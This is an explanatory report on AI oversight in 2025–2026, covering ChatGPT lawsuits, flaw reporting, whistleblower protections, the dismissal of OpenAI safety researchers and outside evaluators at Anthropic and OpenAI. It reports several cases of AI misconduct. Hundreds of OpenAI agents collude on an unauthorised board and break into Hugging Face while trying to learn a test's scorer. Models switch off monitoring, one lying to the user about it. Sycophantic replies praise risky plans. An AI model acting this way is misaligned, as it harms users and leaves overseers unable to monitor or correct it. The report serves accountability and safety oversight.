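- Florida sued in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the states' main charge as false claims of safety. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent.

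OpenAI denies liability. In the Raine case, it blamed the boy's "misuse" of ChatGPT for any harm the product had contributed to, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* recounts. In cases over a shooting at Florida State University, it argued that ChatGPT is not a product and so cannot be a defective one, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

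Two of the suits concern conversations after the October update. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* reports the claim that ChatGPT romanticised death to Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado who was using an older model, in late October 2025. By then, OpenAI had announced that it was sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so if the account is accurate, that safeguard either missed the conversation or did not work. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, allege that on 30 March 2026 he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that he died 23 days later. They say OpenAI alerted nobody, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

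If true, these cases show that serious failures continued, but not how common they were or whether ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide. At roughly the worldwide rate of nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 45,000 of 500 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If it raised the risk by 1%, another 450 would die, an increase almost impossible to detect in the total. If it prevented some suicides, that would be just as hard to detect. To measure the effect, independent researchers would need to use OpenAI's records to compare similar users who received different versions of the model.

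OpenAI has since worked to help its models recognise danger that becomes clear only over time, because the signs may be scattered among ordinary messages. The evidence for that work again comes from the company's internal tests.

### Taking a report from a user to a fix

Families should not have to sue before a dangerous pattern becomes known. Several ways of collecting knowledge of such patterns already exist, but each has a gap that would have mattered in April 2025.

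Incident databases, such as the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's, record events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. They depend heavily on news coverage, so they rarely include a private conversation unless somebody takes it to a journalist or a court. Bug bounties can catch faults before they hurt anyone, but they grew out of computer security, and OpenAI's programme in 2024 excluded problems with its models. Someone who noticed that ChatGPT praised every idea could click thumbs-down or complain on social media, but was unlikely to receive a bounty.

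*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reports of this kind. Researchers would describe flaws on a standard form and follow rules for responsible testing. Companies would accept reports on a broad range of flaws, not just security holes, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it affects, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

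The legal promise is needed because research into flaws can look like misuse. To test whether a chatbot encourages delusions, a researcher has to pretend to have one, perhaps hundreds of times, and may break the company's terms of use by doing so. Without protection, the people best able to document a fault risk losing their accounts or being sued.

Suppose that such a system had existed on 25 April 2025, and that a user noticed ChatGPT congratulating her on a plan to stop taking her prescribed medicine. Her report might have travelled like this:

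1. She repeats the question in ten new conversations, and ChatGPT praises the plan in seven. She fills in the form with the model's name, the date, her exact words, the seven replies and the harm that could follow. She also notes that OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy.
2. An analyst reproduces the fault and finds forty other reports of excessive praise since the day before. One concerns a business idea and another a quarrel with a relative. The analyst groups them as a single flaw that began with the update, and marks it urgent because of the medicine.
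3. The report goes to OpenAI's release team. A coordinating body also sends it to a company that has built a health app on the same model, and to rival developers who train on user ratings.
4. OpenAI restores the earlier version. The user and the analyst then run her question again several hundred times, because a few good answers could miss a fault that had only become rarer.
5. After an agreed period, the coordinating body publishes the flaw, the versions affected, the fix and the failure rate before and after. It leaves out the user's name and medical details. If somebody had actually been harmed, it would also send the case to an incident database.

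OpenAI withdrew the real update in about the time the first four steps would take, so the system might not have saved many hours. Its advantages would have come afterwards, when the health app would have received a warning, rivals would have known what to look for, and the public would have had a measured failure rate instead of the company's assurance. The system would help more with a fault that causes no public outcry, such as one that appears only in long conversations with lonely users.

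### Noise, privacy and control

An open reporting channel attracts mistakes, duplicates and complaints about answers that somebody just disliked. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users sent a report each week, 50,000 would arrive. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 104 full-time staff. A large AI company could afford that many, but a charity that runs an incident database could not. Standard forms would help software group duplicates, so staff could read a few reports from each group and concentrate on the severe ones.

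The duplicates are also useful, because a sudden rise in complaints about flattery on the day of an update suggests that the update caused it, even if most of the individual reports are poor. But as with pilots' reports to NASA, the number of reports doesn't measure how common a fault is. People who enjoy being flattered, for example, won't report it.

Privacy is a harder problem because the best evidence is often the conversation itself. A user can agree to share her own words, but they may describe her husband's illness or a colleague's affair, and those people haven't agreed to share anything. Deleting names won't always hide who they are. A flaw report usually needs only enough of the conversation to reproduce the model's behaviour, so the analyst could often replace private details with invented ones and check that the fault still appears. This would not work for faults that depend on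 months of stored memory, which are among the most worrying.

Reporting a dangerous person raises different problems from reporting a dangerous pattern. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families sued OpenAI for failing to tell the authorities about the shooter's account, which had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). Most warnings about rare events are false, so companies should not pass on every one. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning violence, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the rest. Among ten million users, it would flag 90 real planners and about 10,000 other people. If the company sent every flag to the police, more than 99% of the people they investigated would have planned nothing, and users in distress would learn not to confide in a chatbot. Trained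 staff therefore have to review the flags first, under a written rule about when a threat is specific enough to report.

The last objection is that companies control most of what outsiders can learn. OpenAI published its long account of the April update voluntarily, after a shorter version that Willison had called "relatively thin". He rightly compared the longer one to a good post-mortem of a computer outage, but OpenAI chose what to include, and nobody outside the company could check its account of the testers' warnings. OpenAI also decides which conversations to count as dangerous, and has cautioned that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

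A system like the one Longpre and colleagues propose would reduce that control if the reporter kept a copy of the evidence and could publish it after a fixed period, whether or not the company had acted. Such deadlines are common in computer security and give companies a reason to fix faults promptly. But they cannot expose faults that only the company has seen, in its logs or internal tests. The public learns of those only if the law makes companies report them or someone inside the company decides to disclose them.

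## Staff who raise concerns: OpenAI from 2024 to 2026

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and threatened in its exit documents to take away the vested shares of anyone who refused. These are shares that an employee has already earned by staying for a set time, and they could be worth a great deal of money. The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was content or had signed away the right to criticise. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, said he had given up equity to keep that right.

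When the terms became public, OpenAI said it did not intend to take anyone's shares. It soon dropped the ban on criticism and the threat to take shares, and admitted they had been inappropriate, according to VCPOST's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024). Even if a company never means to carry out such a threat, it can deter people who don't know that.

The sums at stake were also growing. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, reports that a funding round in autumn 2024 valued OpenAI at $157 billion, up from $86 billion. Ignoring dilution by new investors, shares worth $1 million before the round would have been worth about $1.8 million after it. A few weeks earlier, witnesses at a Senate hearing had warned that such valuations could make it harder for employees to speak up.

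On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They argued that confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing their concerns. In the text that VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces, they asked AI companies to accept four principles:

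1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It will give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

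The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee judge when the other channels have failed. The signatories limited it by agreeing that staff should use an adequate anonymous channel first, once one existed. Platformer complained that the signatories gave few details of what had gone wrong. That is fair criticism of the letter as evidence, but the agreements covered some of those details.

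### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, such as a hospital clerk who reports false bills. An AI researcher who reports a model they think is dangerous may not be protected, because the danger often violates no statute.

In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a version of Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. According to a letter to OpenAI from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, Microsoft at first denied this and changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee reported it. In 2024 staff worried that OpenAI was rushing GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a May release date. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) describes the rush as undermining the company's 2023 pledge to the White House. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged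 that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Skipping an internal approval or breaking a voluntary commitment is not in itself illegal, so ordinary whistleblower law might not protect an employee who reported either.

This gap may explain why OpenAI staff based their summer 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces American investor law, on the company's severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements were illegal. The commission's rules forbid agreements that stop people from reporting possible violations to it, so the staff had a legal claim about the agreements that they probably did not have about the safety tests.

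### What newer laws and company policies cover

Legislators have since tried to close the gap in different ways.

| Measure | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague in the same kind of job with power to investigate |
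| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security flaws, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal and state authorities, Congress, or people inside the company |
| EU AI Office channel, open since November 2025 | People who work with a developer of general-purpose AI | Possible breaches of the AI Act | The AI Office, anonymously if they wish |

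SB 53 follows the main argument of the 2024 letter by covering employees' reports of dangers that break no rule. But the danger must be catastrophic, which the law defines narrowly as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would probably not have protected an OpenAI tester who wanted to report the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025. It probably wouldn't protect a product engineer who discovered a catastrophic risk either, because managing such risks isn't the engineer's job.

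Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who makes a report monthly updates on it, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. If a company punishes an employee after a report, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

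The federal bill would protect more people and apply outside California. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it after writing to OpenAI in 2024 about whether it was silencing staff. If the bill has not become law when the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The European channel accepts only reports of possible breaches of the AI Act. But the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to deal with a danger can itself be a breach. EU rules against retaliation were due to cover reports under the Act from August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel, but would probably still depend on American law to keep their job.

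Companies also have internal policies, which outsiders can judge only if they are public. In a July 2024 letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, five senators asked OpenAI whether it followed the rules it imposed on its suppliers, who had to offer reporting channels and protect the people who used them. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy that October. When the Future of Life Institute graded companies in July 2025, it found that only OpenAI had published its policy in full. SB 53 requires large developers to have a reporting channel but doesn't require them to publish the rules for it.

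### Private warnings and a public letter

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by twenty Democratic members of the House, who relied on The New York Times. On 31 August, OpenAI answered an earlier letter from one of these members without mentioning the warnings.

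The warnings seem to have been right. OpenAI later replayed the break-in with its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. By then the company knew what it was looking for, so the monitors might have performed worse at the time. But the two employees had identified the weakness early enough for the company to fix it, and no one outside OpenAI knew they had done so.

In July, after the break-in, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team, had coined the term "pacing", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes her count of 1,386 signatures, which she guessed was 8–10% of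 all staff at frontier developers.

A company can't dismiss a tenth of its researchers the way it can quietly dismiss one critic. The signatories were giving an opinion about the whole industry, so they didn't need to reveal any secrets, but overseers also learned nothing from the letter about faults in any particular model. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing in September, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, so the letter was at most one of several influences on them.

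### The dismissals of October 2026

Since late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models have written out intermediate steps on an internal scratchpad, called the chain of thought, before answering. Staff can read it to see what a model is trying to do, and OpenAI's researchers used it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Before joining OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper on the value of these scratchpads. By the summer of 2026, people at several developers were discussing new designs that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning.

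*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in the *Hindustan Times*, gives the fullest account of what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. In August Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the article "confused", and the company began looking for the source of the leak.

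That month, security staff questioned Korbak, Balesni and Wang and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. News of the dismissals broke on 1 October.

Each of them later described the reason that OpenAI had given.

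| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason given, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the break-in | The way he communicated with METR; contact with a third party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Investigated the break-in; campaigned to keep scratchpads readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission, removed sensitive details and never shared company secrets |
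| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once |

Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni called the stated grounds a pretext, and Wang said the reasons did not add up. All three deny leaking to The Information or sharing confidential material with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the article's source.

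On 8 October the fired safety researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They asked the company to embed outside safety auditors as it had promised, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion with outside researchers. They also asked for clear rules on what contact with outside researchers was allowed.

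OpenAI gave a different account in a statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. Its research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They described a serious breach of trust that went beyond anything in the researchers' letter. They also said that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes, encourages fierce internal debate about safety and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

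OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once. It told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, that this was not the only reason, and that it did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

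### What remains unknown

OpenAI has not disclosed which policies the researchers broke, what information they mishandled or who received it. The researchers say that it never told them in writing either. Korbak says that OpenAI dismissed him over METR. OpenAI does not make that connection in public, and no public document shows who is right. Korbak calls the disappearing-messages setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is plausible, but it erased messages that might have cleared him.

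The timing supports the researchers' account. They worked on the subjects that were most awkward for OpenAI that summer, and OpenAI dismissed all three at once without a written explanation. But OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and employers often have legal reasons not to publish what they know about a former employee. Its agreement with the letter's recommendations is weak evidence in its favour because, as Mowshowitz points out, it would have expressed support whether it meant it or not. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI found a breach and treated it more harshly because of who had committed it.

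The researchers' worry about monitoring had substance, whatever the reason for their dismissal. OpenAI later disclosed two cases in which its models had switched off monitoring systems during a task. In one of them, Astra lied to the user about doing so, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

Their fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR has not come true. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November, though he considers the access weaker than OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

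The effect on other staff is harder to see. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's employees like the one that Boeing carried out among its certifiers in 2016. A small calculation shows why even moderate fear would matter. Suppose that five employees know about a fault and that each would report it with a probability of 30%. The chance that at least one does so is

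1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

If a dismissal makes each of the five 10% likely to speak, the chance that at least one does falls to 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores how the five would influence one another, but overseers could easily lose half of what they would otherwise have heard, even if nobody ordered staff to keep quiet.

Congress may find out more about the dismissals. In their letter of 29 October, the twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had dismissed others who had raised safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. They wanted answers by 13 November, and no public reply is known. As members of the minority party, they could not compel OpenAI to respond. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech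 Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) explains that Democrats will control both chambers and the power to issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027. A committee could then demand the investigation file.

### Secrets that are also hazards

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its designs. A rival that learned how Astra works could copy it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company had also faced an apparent case of espionage, in which the authorities arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meetings. A company that could never dismiss anyone who had raised a safety concern would have no defence against an employee who filed a concern before selling its secrets.

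Employees can usually describe a danger without revealing a trade secret. For example, they can report that nobody is monitoring the tests without disclosing how a model works. The dispute over Astra was harder because a design that hides a model's reasoning is both the trade secret and the hazard. Balesni says he removed company secrets from his proposal before showing it to Greenblatt. The proposal could still make a general argument against such designs, but an outsider could not have used it to judge whether Astra had the problem. That judgment would require someone who is entitled to know the secrets and obliged to keep them confidential.

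SB 53 protects staff who report concerns to certain recipients, and Korbak and Balesni probably both had the kind of job it covers. Their warnings to managers could qualify if the two had reason to see a specific and substantial danger, which is difficult to show for a design that might hide misbehaviour later. Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt would not qualify, because outside evaluators are not on the law's list of recipients. Companies are inviting evaluators in to learn what staff know, but staff who talk to these evaluators have less legal protection than if they had gone to the attorney general.

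A fair procedure would start by telling staff which outsiders they may talk to, about what and by what means. Under its agreement with METR, for instance, Anthropic tells employees to share information except in certain categories, such as model architecture. A written list of exceptions protects staff who follow it. But this one also excludes the subject of the Astra dispute, so staff need a second recipient for anything on the list, such as a government office that can handle trade secrets.

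The employee should also get written reasons that name the rule, the act and the date, and a chance to answer them before the decision is final. The company could keep the document from the public if it contained secrets. Companies are unlikely to offer this voluntarily. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, over an alleged leak, and by his account told him exactly what he had done wrong. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the explicit reason made OpenAI look worse. If he is right, companies have an incentive to say less the next time.

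Finally, whoever decides the case should not report to the executives the employee has criticised. A committee of OpenAI's board would be better than its security team, but directors still owe their duty to the company. An arbitrator chosen by both sides would be more independent. To contain a leak without prejudging the case, the company could cut off the employee's access immediately and keep paying their salary until the ruling.

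The arbitrator would mainly have to decide, as a court would under SB 53, whether the company would have dismissed someone who did the same thing but had never raised a concern. OpenAI's own files would hold part of the answer. If other employees used disappearing messages for work and kept their jobs, the company would have to explain why it treated these three differently. If it had dismissed people in other departments for similar breaches, its account would be much easier to believe.

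## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Overseers who rely on employees' warnings learn only what employees dare to report. An embedded evaluator is an independent organization whose staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems, so they can read the records and question the people who made them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit such evaluators, but on quite different terms.

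### How access grew

The first outside evaluators had access to little more than a model. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, grew out of a group that tested GPT-4 before its release. That group warned that it could not reliably judge the released version unless it could test the final model and train it further. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots. The companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing credits but had not formally committed to giving it access.

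Later tests covered more dangers. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of deception, hacking, laboratory planning and long tasks that the model carries out alone. But testing a model can't show whether the company would notice misbehaviour by the agents its own staff use every day.

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review one of its risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. For the review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents and written answers to its questions, and let it interview key employees. METR announced in March 2026 that a staff member had spent three weeks earlier that year attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses.

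METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, extended this kind of review to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model, read the model's unedited reasoning, and see non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected agents to become substantially more able to do so within months.

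METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

The companies also influenced the pilot in other ways, which METR disclosed. A company could leave without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR mentioned redactions of confidential material only where it thought they mattered greatly to its conclusions. It was slower to contest redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was hard to defend and not very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but an evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to set a higher standard of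 proof for criticism than for praise.

METR criticized Anthropic bluntly despite depending on access. In the same month, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and to its questions, which it considered coarse and poorly framed.

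### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing site. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to its technical report on the incident.

OpenAI then let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, investigate. METR published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

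Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total. Reading 70,000 messages or files at 30 seconds each would take about 583 hours. Three people who did nothing but read for ten hours a day would have 180 hours over six days, enough to read less than a third of them.

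They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The investigators could check the agents' most important claims against the original messages, but they could not easily find what the agents had overlooked, so their account is more trustworthy on the events it describes than on whether there were others.

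A second exercise at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, overlapped with the investigation. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the company's monitoring of its agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but they had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI later told the researchers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this.

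OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not disclose on their own whether it had. Readers who don't know whether anything is missing can't judge how far to trust a summary, although some details about a monitoring system should stay private because attackers could use them. METR and Redwood expected later evaluations to be more open.

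### Two pledges and an argument over publication

On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

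Both companies also promised not to control what evaluators published. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had shifted by 8 October.

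The companies feared that evaluators would take company secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that Reuters' account did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators controlled their own methods and conclusions if it had worked with them before, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports, and said that redacting confidential information was its standard practice.

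METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let evaluators tell readers about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that met many of these requests.

### The two arrangements compared

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted outsiders to have deep access because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and report their conclusions. To do this, they need expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish.

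Anthropic offers outside evaluators three levels of access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators at the lowest level examine one narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. The top level adds employee-like access, and so far only METR has it. Anthropic had also named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator, but in October Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

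OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November and gave each a defined task.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; test its monitoring again | Narrower scope than METR had proposed; the monitoring test has only preliminary agreement |
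| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo has described its terms in the most detail, so they offer the best comparison with METR's at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
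|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people; no end date reported | Six people for four months |
| Access | Office space, company computers and internal tools, roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Code, data, training records and models that bear on the agreed claims |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material that is technically infeasible or risky to share, or that is intellectual property |
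| Talks with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Staff whom OpenAI has selected; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publishing what staff say | No separate rule reported | Only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can publicly dispute a redaction | Confidential material, including evidence for a conclusion; Apollo can explain what the loss means |
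| Payment | Evaluators should not depend financially on Anthropic | Not known |

The most important difference is who chooses the questions. At Anthropic, METR can report on risks, incidents and safety practices as it sees fit. Apollo, by contrast, has agreed to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. These claims are precise enough for Apollo to contradict, unlike most promises in the industry. But no one is responsible for finding a fault outside the four claims unless one of the other three assessors covers it.

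METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI, for example, concentrates on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test. METR's assessment might not cover a similar failure in a test unconnected with that training run.

Anthropic withholds one important subject from the evaluators, the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the issue is important enough. But Anthropic decides whether to share them, even if a design might hide a model's reasoning, as in the dispute over Astra.

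METR also keeps its embedded team's material from the rest of its staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This makes leaks less likely, but it loses some of the advantage of having one overseer for several firms. Now that METR is to examine OpenAI as well, the people who know one company's practices best may be unable to compare them with the other's.

### When an employee tells an evaluator something

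The rules on conversations with staff affect how much inside knowledge an evaluator can pick up by chance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that, under Apollo's agreement, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to criticise a manager would have to do so with the company's knowledge. Some staff may prefer to say nothing, since OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers weeks earlier.

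Under a second rule, Apollo can publish what approved staff tell it only if records or OpenAI confirm it. Suppose an engineer says her team skipped a safety test in May to meet a deadline. Apollo can search for a record of the test and publish the finding if the records prove her right. Otherwise it can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the claim is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

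There is a reasonable case for this rule, because an engineer can misremember or know only half the story, and a report full of rumour would mislead people. But evaluators could deal with that by labelling the claim as one person's account and printing the company's answer beside it. The attestation rule gives OpenAI the final say over facts that nobody wrote down. OpenAI has the least incentive to confirm them when they are embarrassing, although refusing may look bad if Apollo reports it.

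### Does OpenAI's pilot keep Altman's promise?

Several AI safety researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and had the final say on much of what they would examine.

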